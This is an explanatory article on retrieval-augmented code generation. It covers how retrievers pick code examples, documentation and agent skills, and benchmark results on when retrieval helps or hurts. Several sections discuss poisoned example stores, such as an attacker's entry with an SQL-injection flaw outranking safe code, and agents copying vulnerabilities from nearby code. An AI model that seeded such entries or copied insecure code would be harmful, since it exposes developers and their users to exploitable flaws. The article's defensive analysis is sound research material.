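# Retrieved code examples in the prompts of code-generation models: what they add, and what irrelevant or poisoned entries do

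## How retrieved examples steer a code model

In retrieval-augmented code generation (RACG), a program searches a collection of code examples, documentation or past fixes for items that resemble the developer's request and adds the closest ones to a language model's prompt. The model then generates code from both the request and the retrieved items.

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text and code to continue whatever text it receives, one fragment at a time. What it learns is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stop changing when training ends, so they contain nothing about a library released after that or a company's private code. Retrieval fills this gap without changing the model. Whoever runs the system can add a manual page in the morning and get code that uses it that afternoon, but they can also add an example with a security hole in the same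 way.

The *example store* is the collection that the examples come from, which papers call a knowledge base, a datastore or a corpus. An *entry* is one item in it, such as a function with its description or a page of documentation. The *retriever* ranks the entries, and the *generator*, a language model, writes the code.

### From a request to a program

Before a code model can retrieve examples, somebody has to collect source material and cut it into entries. How it is cut matters because source files can be very long. Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *CODERAG-BENCH*, assembled a test store of about 25 million documents in which the average GitHub file was some 26 times as long as the average short programming solution. They found that pieces of 200 to 800 tokens (a token is a word fragment or symbol) often worked best. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*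 (2025) lists methods including overlapping windows that slide along a file and cuts that follow the meaning of the text. Cursor, which makes a code editor built around AI models, has described cutting along functions, classes and logical blocks. A poorly placed cut can separate a function from the safety check that its caller performs, so an entry can be unsafe even when the software it came from is safe.

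Next, an embedding model turns each entry into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The embedding models that Wang and colleagues compared produced lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. No single number has a readable meaning, but related items have embeddings that are close together. The model is trained on matching pairs, such as a request and the documentation that answers it. Training adjusts the model until the embeddings in true pairs are closer to each other than those in mismatched pairs. Embeddings can therefore match items that share no words. In Cursor's example, the question "where do we handle authentication?" leads to a file about sessions that never contains the word "authentication".

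The system stores all these lists in a vector index, a database built to find near neighbours quickly. It can do this work in advance but has to redo it for any entry that changes.

When a request comes in, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers too. Some systems first reformat the request to resemble an entry. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) extracts any file names and code fragments from the question and puts them in a template like the one it uses for stored code. It also shortens an entry's explanation and code if the entry is too long for the embedding model, so an embedding may reflect only part of the entry. The retriever then scores the entries against the request and keeps the *top-k*, the k highest-ranked entries, where the operator chooses k.

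Many systems add a second ranking. The first pass is fast because it compares lists of numbers computed separately. A re-ranker is a slower model that takes the request and one candidate entry together and scores the pair, which is affordable for a shortlist and hopeless for millions of entries. Wang and colleagues re-ranked the top 100 and put five entries in front of the task. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write these stages as functions, which combine into two lines:

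$$E_q = \text{Rerank}\big(q,\ \text{Retrieve}(q, C, K),\ k\big)$$

$$y = \text{LLM}(q, E_q)$$

Here *q* is the request, *C* the store, *K* the size of the shortlist, *k* the number of entries kept after re-ranking, and *y* the generated code. In the second line, the generator works from the request and the *k* remaining entries. Other entries in the store can affect its output only if its weights already hold their content.

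### Similarity measures topic

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

To compute the score, the retriever multiplies the two lists position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In a toy version with three numbers per embedding, the request for the customer function has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Every vector in this example has length 1, so the division changes nothing, and the first score, against (0.6, 0.8, 0), is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

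| Entry | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an order by its number | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Open a connection to the database | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Print a customer's name on a label | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |
| Fetch a customer by name, safe code | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| Fetch a customer by name, unsafe code | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 |

The last two rows matter most. Both entries describe exactly the requested task, and both score 1.00. The unsafe function inserts the customer's name directly into the database command, so a specially written name can change what the command does, while the safe function passes the name separately. With k = 2, these entries take both example slots, and the good order-fetching example is left out.

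The exact tie assumes that the system embeds only the description. If it also embeds the code, the two versions get slightly different vectors, since a missing check may be only one line in forty. The embedding model's training gives no reason to expect this difference to favour the safe version, because the training pairs record which text goes with which code and not whether the code is any good. A re-ranker trained on relevance has the same problem, since its high scores also reflect what an entry is about rather than the quality of its code.

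### Searching by words instead

The older alternative needs no embeddings. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still everywhere in search engines, scores an entry by the words it shares with the request:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}|d|}\right)}$$

For each word *t* of the request, *f(t,d)* is the number of times it occurs in entry *d*, and IDF(*t*) is a weight that is larger for words that few entries contain. A rare function name that occurs in both the request and the entry therefore adds a lot to the score, while "the" adds almost nothing. The constant *k*₁ makes each further repetition of a word add less, and *b* sets how much a long entry's score is reduced for its length, |*d*|. Wang and colleagues used the common settings of 1.2 for *k*₁ and 0.75 for *b*.

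Neither approach is better on every task. Wang and colleagues scored retrievers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for placing the right entries nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 averaged 57.7 and the best embedding model 67.0. On data-science questions that call for library documentation, BM25 scored 5.2 and the best embedding model 33.1. But on completing functions inside a repository (all of a project's files), BM25 scored 93.2, ahead of most of the embedding models, presumably because code in one project reuses the same names. BM25 was also far faster, taking 0.02 milliseconds per search against 113 for the strongest open embedding model.

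Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, went further and recommended BM25. On two of their three datasets, it gave the largest improvement for all three generators they tried (CodeGen, UniXcoder and CodeT5). But these generators are small by current standards and were retrained on the retrieved material, so the recommendation may not carry over. Other retrievers match exact function names, follow a graph of function calls, or combine several signals; Tao, Li and colleagues (2025) survey these in *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. BM25 doesn't protect against bad entries either, because a wrong function under the right description shares just as many words with the request as a correct one would.

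### What the stores hold and who fills them

The simplest entry is a task paired with its solution. Wang and colleagues made about 1,100 of these from two sets of programming exercises. The rest of their store covers the other common kinds of entry: 34,000 pages of library documentation, 79,400 online tutorials, 1.7 million files from GitHub repositories and 23.5 million posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Security-focused systems instead store patches that fixed known vulnerabilities, or written advice about a type of weakness. The aim is for the generator to apply the fix to new code.

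Who wrote an entry matters as much as what it contains. A company can fill a store from its own repositories and internal manuals, and the entries are then as good as the company's code. A curator, often a research group, may assemble a dataset that many others reuse without inspecting it. The public writes Stack Overflow and tldr, a project where volunteers maintain short help pages for more than 2,500 commands. Gadey and colleagues point out that people who build stores from public repositories and datasets tend to assume those sources are benign.

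Models also increasingly contribute to the material in their own prompts. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) describes a set-up in which the coding tool reviews a finished session and proposes changes to the instruction file that it will load at the start of the next one. GitHub (2026) has added an experimental feature to its assistant Copilot that records a developer's past chats in a searchable local database. If a model's output can end up in its later prompts, an uncaught mistake can return as an example.

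### Why the generator follows what it is shown

Putting examples in a prompt works because of *in-context learning*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, showed that a large model can pick up a task from demonstrations in its prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, without any change to its weights. The model was trained to continue text plausibly, so after several functions that handle errors in a certain way, it is likely to write another that does the same.

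Unlike retrieval, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, because developers continue its training on chosen examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex, the early code model behind GitHub Copilot, by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python files. Fine-tuning affects every later request, and removing the effect requires more training or a return to the earlier weights. A retrieved entry affects only the prompts that contain it. Deleting it from the store keeps it out of the next request, but code it has already shaped stays wherever developers have put it.

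Code models tend to continue the patterns in their prompt, including mistakes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and that the gap grew with the size of the model.

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are distinct from RACG in the strict sense. A coding agent is a language model that works over many steps, using tools to search a project, open and edit its files, and run tests. It chooses which of the project's files to open, so nobody has to build an example store or rank entries by similarity. The files still end up in the prompt, so the model imitates them as it would imitate retrieved examples.

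Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave current agents identical tasks and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure code 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Averaged over five models, the gap was 35.4 percentage points. In a second experiment, the agents wrote new web applications alongside finished ones that they didn't need to consult. The gap between having secure and insecure applications alongside averaged only 7.8 points, and the insecure ones lowered the rate of secure code by 3.4 points compared with having no existing applications. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that agents copy more when the task makes them rely on existing code. That seems right,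 though the two experiments also differ in programming language and type of flaw.

Ignorance does not seem to be the main trouble. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5%. (A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.)

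By contrast, *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, found that models shown a single vulnerable function did not learn the vulnerability from it. Models that saw a patched function did no better than models that saw the flawed one. The experiments limited each function to 2,000 characters, and one short example may be too little to copy from. In their web tasks, Sun and colleagues found that five neighbours influenced the agents more than one did when the agents were told to follow the existing style. The strength of imitation therefore depends on the set-up, ranging from nothing measurable to half of all outputs, so no single figure would meaningfully describe how much models copy.

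### Where the method came from and who uses it now

Using retrieved examples to guide code generation is older than today's chat models. *A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (2018) presented a system that found a similar past example and edited it into the answer. Its test set was drawn from 76,000 Python functions. *Retrieval-Based Neural Code Generation* (2018) retrieved pieces of syntax trees, which represent a program's nested structure.

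Parvez, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) built REDCODER, described in *Retrieval Augmented Code Generation and Summarization*, to imitate a programmer who looks up old code and adapts it. It clearly shows today's two-step design, retrieval followed by generation. REDCODER searched about 1.4 million functions from open-source GitHub projects, appended up to ten of them to the request and generated code from the result. Its generator accepted only 512 tokens, so much of the retrieved code was cut off. Parvez and colleagues also had to fine-tune the generator.

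In *DocPrompting*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022) retrieved documentation instead of examples, arguing that human programmers read the documentation when they face an unfamiliar library. Their Python store had 35,763 entries, each describing one function, and they stressed that new entries could be added without retraining. They fine-tuned every generator except Codex, whose weights were not public. For Codex, they put three worked examples and the retrieved documentation in the prompt, and nearly everyone now uses this prompt-only approach.

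Makers of coding tools disagree about whether the tools still need a vector index. Anthropic's Claude Code has none. It opens files and runs grep, a standard program that finds every line containing a given string. Anthropic argues that an index goes out of date as a busy team changes the code, and then returns functions that someone renamed two weeks ago. It concedes that plain search works best when the model has enough context to know where to start. An engineer at Cline, another maker of coding agents, told the blog jxnl.co (2025) that he had become "actively anti-RAG" for coding agents after years of working with retrieval.

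Cursor first supported embedding search, then moved away from it. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Cursor's Heule, Jia and Jain reported that adding embedding search to grep raised the accuracy of answers about a codebase by 12.5% on average, and called it "currently necessary" for the best results. The effect with real users was much smaller. Developers kept 0.3% more of the agent's code, or 2.6% more in projects of at least 1,000 files. By August 2026 Cursor was phasing out the index. When a user, Alphayellowcat, raised the change on the company's forum in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff replied that models had become so good with grep that the embeddings no longer helped in a meaningful way. Another user objected that grep needs a search word, which people lack when asking about a concept. The reply was that the agent now tries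 several candidate words at once.

GitHub has moved the opposite way. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced in March that the agent could search by meaning as well as by text. By May, the index covered every project opened in the company's editor. The measured benefit was a 2% reduction in task time, with no change in quality. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* describes a similar index for its own platform.

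All of these figures come from companies testing their own products, and none is large enough to settle the argument. They do affect how widely the experiments on example stores apply. A study that fills a vector index with bad entries applies directly to systems that retrieve from such an index, but only partly to a grep-based agent, which finds its material differently and mostly within one project, though it may copy what it finds just as readily.

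### Two conditions for an entry to matter

An entry, good or bad, changes the generated code only if the retriever puts it in the prompt and the generator then follows it. In symbols:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If an entry reaches the prompt for 90 of 100 requests and the generator follows it in half of those, it has an effect in 45. Zhou and colleagues similarly split the probability of the generated code into the probability of selecting a set of documents and the probability of the code given that set. Gadey and colleagues treat the two steps as goals an attacker must achieve in turn, with nothing gained from achieving only one.

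The formula doesn't include the size of the store. An entry can rank first for the request it matches even among ten million others, while one with a thousand near-duplicates may never make the top five. The first probability, that the entry reaches the prompt, depends on which requests are counted. An entry about fetching customers by name may reach the prompt for nearly every request on that subject but for almost none of a company's requests overall. Experiments that test only the matching requests will correctly report a high figure, but that figure is a poor guide to daily use. The instruction file that Claude Code loads in every session is the extreme case, because its first probability is 1 and its effect depends entirely on the second.

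Measuring the effect takes a few standard quantities. For working code it is *pass@1*, the share of tasks whose first generated solution passes the tests. Chen and colleagues took the measure over from earlier work and applied it to HumanEval, their new set of 164 hand-written problems with 7.7 tests each on average. To reduce noise they generated *n* solutions per problem, counted the *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

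$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For *k* = 1, this reduces to the average of *c*/*n*. Here *k* is the number of attempts and is unrelated to the *k* in top-k. Pass@1 depends entirely on what the tests check, so the unsafe customer function would pass because it returns the right record for every ordinary name.

Researchers classify security flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of types of weakness. The flaw in the customer function is CWE-89, SQL injection. A CVE number instead identifies one particular published flaw in one particular product. The *vulnerability rate* is the share of generated programs judged to contain a weakness, and it depends heavily on how the programs are judged. Sun and colleagues attacked each program with working exploits. A successful exploit proves that the flaw is there, but a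 failed one may have missed a flaw, so their counts are a minimum. Many other studies use a second language model as the judge, and such an LLM judge can both miss real flaws and report flaws that do not exist.

A vulnerability rate also means little without the *clean-store baseline*, the rate measured with no bad entry in the store, because generators write insecure code even without a bad example. Suppose a bad entry reaches the prompt for 90 of 100 requests, and 63 of the resulting 90 programs (70%) have the flaw. If the same generator produces the flaw 30% of the time from a clean store, 27 of the 63 would have been flawed anyway, and the entry accounts for the other 36.

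## Benchmark experiments with clean stores

A fair test of retrieval runs the same generator on the same tasks with and without retrieved entries. Researchers often add a third run in which they skip the search and put the right document straight into the prompt. The difference between that score and the score with retrieved entries shows how much an imperfect retriever lowers performance.

Wang and colleagues did all three in 2024 with their store of 25 million documents, ten retrievers and ten generators. The strongest generator was GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date.

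The right document depends on the task. For the short exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, it is the solution, which Wang and colleagues removed from the store for the ordinary retrieval runs. For tasks that call a library, it is the documentation of the functions needed. In RepoEval, the model fills in a missing function in a real project, and the right document is a set of 20-line snippets from the finished project. In SWE-bench Lite, the model resolves a reported problem in a GitHub project, and the right documents are the files that the real fix edited.

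The scores below are pass@1 percentages for GPT-3.5-turbo, except in the last row, which uses GPT-4o. The fourth column gives the lowest and highest scores among five retrieval set-ups.

| Task set | Kind of task | No retrieval | Retrieved entries | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short exercises | 72.6 | 64.0 to 75.0 | 91.5 |
| MBPP | Short exercises | 70.8 | 66.8 to 72.6 | 72.6 |
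| DS-1000 | Data science with common libraries | 43.7 | 36.7 to 37.4 | 42.9 |
| ODEX | 79 libraries | 41.7 | 36.2 to 41.0 | 40.3 |
| ODEX-hard | The 20 least-used libraries in ODEX | 17.2 | 13.8 to 24.1 | 24.1 |
| RepoEval | Missing function in a project | 23.9 | 30.8 to 49.6 | 39.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Reported problem in a project | 2.3 | 6.7 to 21.7 | 30.7 |

The 19-point gain on HumanEval is expected, since the prompt included the answer. Solutions to other exercises made almost no difference. On DS-1000, every retriever lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by at least six points, and even the correct documentation page didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that strong models had already memorised the common libraries, so the documentation could only distract them.

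Retrieval helped a lot on repository-level tasks. On RepoEval, the best set-up scored ten points higher than prompts with the correct snippets, presumably because it brought in more of the surrounding code. On SWE-bench Lite, retrieval raised GPT-4o's score from 2.3 to 21.7, nine points short of its score with the correct files. But the model that scored 2.3 had to repair a project without seeing its code, so most of the gain comes from seeing the code at all. Embedding search is only one way to provide that code, and today's coding agents open the files themselves.

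Weak baselines inflate some of the other gains. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 2.4 on MBPP without retrieval (10.4 in another of the paper's tables). It scored 34.8 when given the right solution and over 50 when given retrieved solutions to other exercises. Since it did better with solutions to other exercises, it probably learned from the examples how to format its reply.

Wang and colleagues also tried a mixed store, putting the top entry from each of the five sources into the prompt. With GPT-4o on HumanEval this worked as well as handing over the answer, but here the store still contained the answers. On ODEX, the mixture lowered the score from 44.6 to 39.6, although programming solutions alone had raised it to 49.2. On RepoEval, GPT-4o scored 32.4 without retrieval, 62.2 with entries from the project itself, and 54.2 when public sources joined them. The additional entries were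 honest and came from respectable places, and they still cost eight points. (The experiments with irrelevant entries, covered later, look at why similar code can lower a score.)

### Less-used libraries

Only the ODEX-hard row supports the usual argument for retrieval, that it supplies what the model never learned, and its sample is very small. Every published score on that subset is a multiple of 1/29, so the subset seems to contain 29 problems, and the gain from 17.2 to 24.1 is two more problems solved.

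In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 1,017 functions. They chose four Python libraries that fewer than 100,000 files on GitHub import: Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas for data analysis, and Ivy for machine learning. For each function, they took an example from its documentation page and removed the line that calls the function. They gave the model the code before that line and the expected output, and asked it to restore the line. The model passed if its code produced that output.

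The four generators solved an average of 19.3% of the Ibis tasks without documentation, 57.1% with five pages retrieved by BM25, and 74.2% with only the right page. Across the four libraries, retrieval raised the average pass rate by 83% to 220% in relative terms. The researchers also tested the models on 139 functions from Pandas, a data library that over five million GitHub files import. Retrieval raised the pass rate there from 56.3% to 80.0%, a gain of 24 points compared with 38 for Ibis. Documentation therefore still helped with a well-known library, unlike in the DS-1000 results.

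These main tests have a serious limitation because the stored page contained the example from which the task was cut, including the missing line. Chen and colleagues did this deliberately to measure the upper limit. They also ran a second test on 133 Ivy functions whose documentation had more than one example, and the stored page showed a different example from the one used in the task. Given the right page without a search, the four generators still rose from between 41% and 56% to between 66% and 83%. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on copying the answer, although this test leaves out the retriever's mistakes.

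The retriever's mistakes matter here because similar functions have similar pages. For one Polars task, BM25 returned the correct page, for `starts_with`, along with the page for `ends_with` and three others. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the strongest of the four generators, picked `ends_with`, but it solved the task when given only the correct page.

### What the example code contributes

A documentation page usually has a description, a list of parameters and some example code. Chen and colleagues deleted each in turn. Removing the description or the parameter list changed little. Removing the example code cut the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 66–82% to 22–39%, depending on the library.

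Most of that drop came from retrieval. The request in these tasks is code, so without example code to match it, no retriever placed the right page in the top five for more than a third of the tasks. When given the right page without its example, the same model still scored 56% to 84%, compared with 79% to 90% with the example. Both results overstate the value of examples in general, because the deleted example contained the answer.

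On the 133 functions with mismatched examples, deleting the example raised the scores of all four generators. The two weakest gained the most, with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite rising from 69.2% to 79.7% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66.2% to 78.2%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only one more task without the example. A fifth model of the same size, trained to reason at length before answering, solved two more tasks with the example than without it.

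The failures show the imitation described earlier. One task needed a function call with the padding option "SAME", but the documentation page's only example used "VALID", and the larger Qwen model copied it. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each option, the model chose "SAME". They recommend that documentation show several different uses of each function, which seems sensible, though the evidence here comes from one task.

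Developers more often describe what they want in words. In a smaller test on Polars, GPT-4o turned each example into a written request, and the models had to write the whole program. The average pass rate rose from 21.4% to 42.7% with retrieved pages, but only to 27.7% when the pages had no example code. The store again contained the example from which each request was written.

### The best retriever depends on the store

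In the documentation tests, the word-matching formula BM25 usually placed the right page in the top five for 72% to 94% of tasks, compared with 21% to 72% for an OpenAI embedding model. But the request shared whole lines with the stored example, which is ideal for word matching. With mismatched examples, BM25's performance dropped to the embedding model's level.

Yang and colleagues, who recommended BM25, used the training part of each of their three datasets as its store. CONCODE contains Java methods from about 33,000 GitHub projects, CoNaLa contains short Python answers from Stack Overflow, and HearthStone contains Python classes for 665 cards in a computer game. BM25 led except on CoNaLa, where two of the three fine-tuned generators, CodeGen and UniXcoder, did best with CoCoSoDa, a model trained for code search.

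An unsuitable retriever could produce much worse results than no retrieval. RetroMAE, which was built to search ordinary text, cut CodeGen's BLEU score on HearthStone from 50.4 to 9.4. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the output shares with a reference answer. None of the study's metrics involved running the code, so a correct program written differently from the reference can score badly, and a near-copy with a fatal bug can score well.

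The largest gain that Yang and colleagues report is also less impressive than it seems. Examples retrieved by BM25 raised the number of exact matches on HearthStone by an average of 41.6%, but the test set has only 66 cards, so the three generators gained two, three and six matches. Card definitions are also very alike, so a generator can get much of a definition right by copying the nearest one and changing a few fields.

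Their additional runs with larger models weaken the case for BM25. With ChatGLM, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder as generators, CoCoSoDa came first on CONCODE and CoNaLa, mostly by small margins. BM25 came first only on HearthStone.

In another study, retrieval with BM25 lowered scores substantially. Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, built a store from 143,000 Python questions and answers and tested five small open models on HumanEval and MBPP. When BM25 searched the unprocessed questions and answers, average pass@1 fell from 49.0% without retrieval to 34.8% on HumanEval, and from 45.4% to 35.2% on MBPP. Retrieval with an embedding model scored slightly higher than no retrieval on HumanEval (50.0%) but much lower on MBPP (32.2%).

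Seddik and colleagues then changed the entries by extracting the functions and splitting each one into nested blocks, such as loops and conditions, while recording which block sits inside which. They computed an embedding for every block, and the system retrieved the one closest to the request. It then removed each of that block's branches in turn and kept the version closest to the request. This raised the averages to 55.0% and 48.2%, above the scores without retrieval. On HumanEval, the method added about 87 tokens to the prompt, compared with 226 for BM25 and 349 for the embedding model. A shorter addition contains less that can mislead the model, which fits Wang and colleagues' result that whole GitHub files in the prompt sharply lowered HumanEval scores (to 3.7%) while short pieces did not (29.3%).

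Retrieval changes the scores of stronger models very little. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of HumanEval without retrieval and between 94.5% and 95.1% with it. GPT-4o gained about one point on HumanEval and moved between −0.8 and +1.6 points on MBPP. Models have improved a great deal since, and these two benchmarks contain almost nothing that a current model doesn't know, so they can no longer show whether retrieval is useful.

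### Gains that hide losses

An average says how many more tasks a model solved, but the tasks that it solves with retrieval need not include all those it solved without. Suppose that a generator passes 60 of 100 tasks alone. With retrieval it gains 12 and loses 8:

| | Passes with retrieval | Fails with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without retrieval** | 52 | 8 |
| **Fails without retrieval** | 12 | 28 |

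Suppose retrieval raises a model's score on 100 tasks from 60% to 64% because the model solves 12 new tasks but fails 8 that it used to solve. A paper would report the four-point rise, while a developer who switched retrieval on would find that 8 of the 60 tasks that used to work, or 13%, had stopped working. Most people would much prefer a system that reached 64% by gaining four tasks and losing none.

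The counts also show how weak the evidence for the gain is. Only the 20 tasks that changed say anything about whether retrieval helps. If it made no difference on average, each of them would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time:

$$2 \sum_{i=12}^{20} \binom{20}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.50$$

A four-point improvement on 100 tasks could therefore be due to chance, and many of the differences in this section are about that size.

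Seddik and colleagues call retrieval a "high-variance intervention" and recommend that studies report both what it helps and what it hurts. They don't give a full count, but part of it can be worked out from their other figures. On HumanEval's 164 problems, their block method raised CodeLlama-7B from 33% to 40%, a net gain of 11 or 12 problems. It solved 16 problems that the model failed both without retrieval and with BM25, so it must have lost at least four that the model could solve alone.

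Similar reasoning shows that retrieval both fixed and broke problems for Claude Sonnet 4, although its scores appear flat. Without retrieval, the model failed six problems. Seddik and colleagues calculated that an ideal chooser, which always picks a passing solution if any set-up produced one, would score 100%, so at least one retrieval run must have fixed each of the six failures. Each run that fixed a failure still solved fewer problems in total than the run without retrieval, so it must also have failed at least two problems that the model had solved without retrieval.

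Retrieval also changes how programs fail. With the block method, StarCoder2 produced 147 programs on MBPP that ran and gave a wrong answer, down from 198. But 18 programs failed because of bad indentation, an error the model had never made without retrieval. Seddik and colleagues think that inserted code, or the model's copying of it, disturbed the layout. Results were also worse on text-handling tasks. An embedding of a request to swap upper and lower case, turning "Hello" into "hELLO", may represent the greeting but not the capitalization.

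Their remedy is to generate one solution under each setup, discard those that don't run, and keep the one whose embedding is closest to the request. This raised the small models' averages to 59.8% on HumanEval and 60.6% on MBPP. But the comparison is between several attempts and one, and several attempts without retrieval might also have done well. For the four commercial models, the gain was 0.1 points on HumanEval and 1.0 on MBPP.

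The documentation study found a much better balance of gains and losses. With retrieved pages, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained 457 of the 1,017 tasks (44.9%) and lost 42 (4.1%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. Still, about one in twelve of the changed results was a loss, even though the store contained the answer.

### Search inside coding agents

Most developers now use retrieval through an agent, which can search again if the first search fails. The evidence on semantic search in such agents still comes from the vendors' own tests, described earlier.

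Heule and colleagues reported an average gain of 12.5% in answer accuracy for Cursor, ranging from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. According to a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), the gain was roughly 24% for Composer, Cursor's own model, and the test predates Composer 2. In the live comparison with real users, dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common without embedding search. Heule and colleagues attribute the much smaller effects there to the live test counting every request, including the many that need no search. That explanation is fair, but it also means the smaller figures describe the difference a customer would notice.

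Cursor trained its embedding model to reproduce a language model's rankings of which pieces of code would have helped most at each step of finished agent sessions. This rewards usefulness to the task instead of similarity of topic, but it still doesn't reward safe code.

The small time saving in GitHub's own test suggests that the remaining benefit of an index is to get a good agent to the same code slightly sooner.

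### Curated and model-written guidance

Agents also use *skills*, a newer kind of entry. Each skill is a folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent sees which skills are available and opens those that seem relevant. This doesn't require an embedding search, but it affects the prompt in much the same way.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 87 tasks from eight fields with and without skills that people had written or selected. They used 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three attempts each, and used fixed tests to decide whether a task passed. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Software engineering gained 11.6 points, the second-smallest gain of the eight fields, and natural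 science gained 28.8. Li, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to models having seen far more about programming in training than about, say, processing scientific signals.

These averages also hide losses on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the ones Li and colleagues examined, the skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the agent would have chosen by itself, or sent it to a tool it couldn't debug. Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length skills added 21.5, while the most exhaustive ones added 0.7.

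The benchmark probably overstates how much skills help, because it excluded proposed tasks on which scores with and without skills showed no measurable difference. It also had no control in which the agent received the same amount of irrelevant text.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han and Zhang, 2026) tested 98 public software-engineering skills, each matched to a real GitHub project. Across 3,920 paired comparisons with four agent set-ups, only a few skills helped, by up to 17.7 points, where they supplied a step the agent would otherwise have left out. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), summarizing that work, adds that some skills made results worse because they conflicted with the project. This is the more realistic estimate for somebody downloading a skill from the internet.

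Skills help less when agents have to pick them out from others. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) describes tests in which agents first received the curated SkillsBench skills, then received them alongside distracting ones, and then had to search a collection of 34,000. Performance fell with each change. When the collection no longer contained the curated skills, agents did little better than with no skills.

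Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills for a task and then solve it with only those. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas curated skills had raised their scores by 18 to 25 points. Some of the self-written skills were confidently wrong, but in other cases the agent never opened what it had written, or writing took effort that it needed for the task, so bad advice doesn't account for the whole loss. The average loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, according to *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026), a survey of such skills.

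The more recent *Skill∞* (October 2026) introduced a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on SkillsBench, the agent passed 45.5% of tasks without a skill, 42.9% with skills it had written itself, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with the optimised ones. The optimised skills did better than the curated ones in software engineering (65.7% against 47.1%) but worse in cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%). Unrevised skills written by the model were still worse than none here, but automatically improved ones can beat those written by people, so whether an entry has been checked to work now seems to matter more than who wrote it.

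### When retrieval pays

The results look less contradictory once the starting score is taken into account. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the generator solves alone, *f* the share of its failures that retrieval fixes, and *b* the share of its successes that retrieval breaks. The change in the pass rate is then

$$\Delta = f(1-p) - bp$$

A retriever that fixes and breaks the same shares of answers can look useless on one benchmark and excellent on another, depending on how often the model succeeds without it. Claude Sonnet 4 has *p* = 0.963 on HumanEval, so fixing half of its failures would add only 1.9 points, and breaking 2% of its successes would cancel that gain. On Polars, where the four generators averaged 18.5% without retrieval, fixing half of the failures would add 41 points, and breaking 2% of the successes would subtract 0.4.

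The best direct evidence that retrieved examples help with unfamiliar libraries comes from the documentation study. The large gains it reports are upper limits, but examples still helped when they no longer gave away the answer.

The evidence that retrieval helps with private code is indirect. RepoEval and SWE-bench Lite use public projects, and retrieval brought large gains on them even though a model may have seen parts of those projects in training. A model won't have seen a company's internal code, so access to it should matter at least as much. A capable agent may get enough access by opening files.

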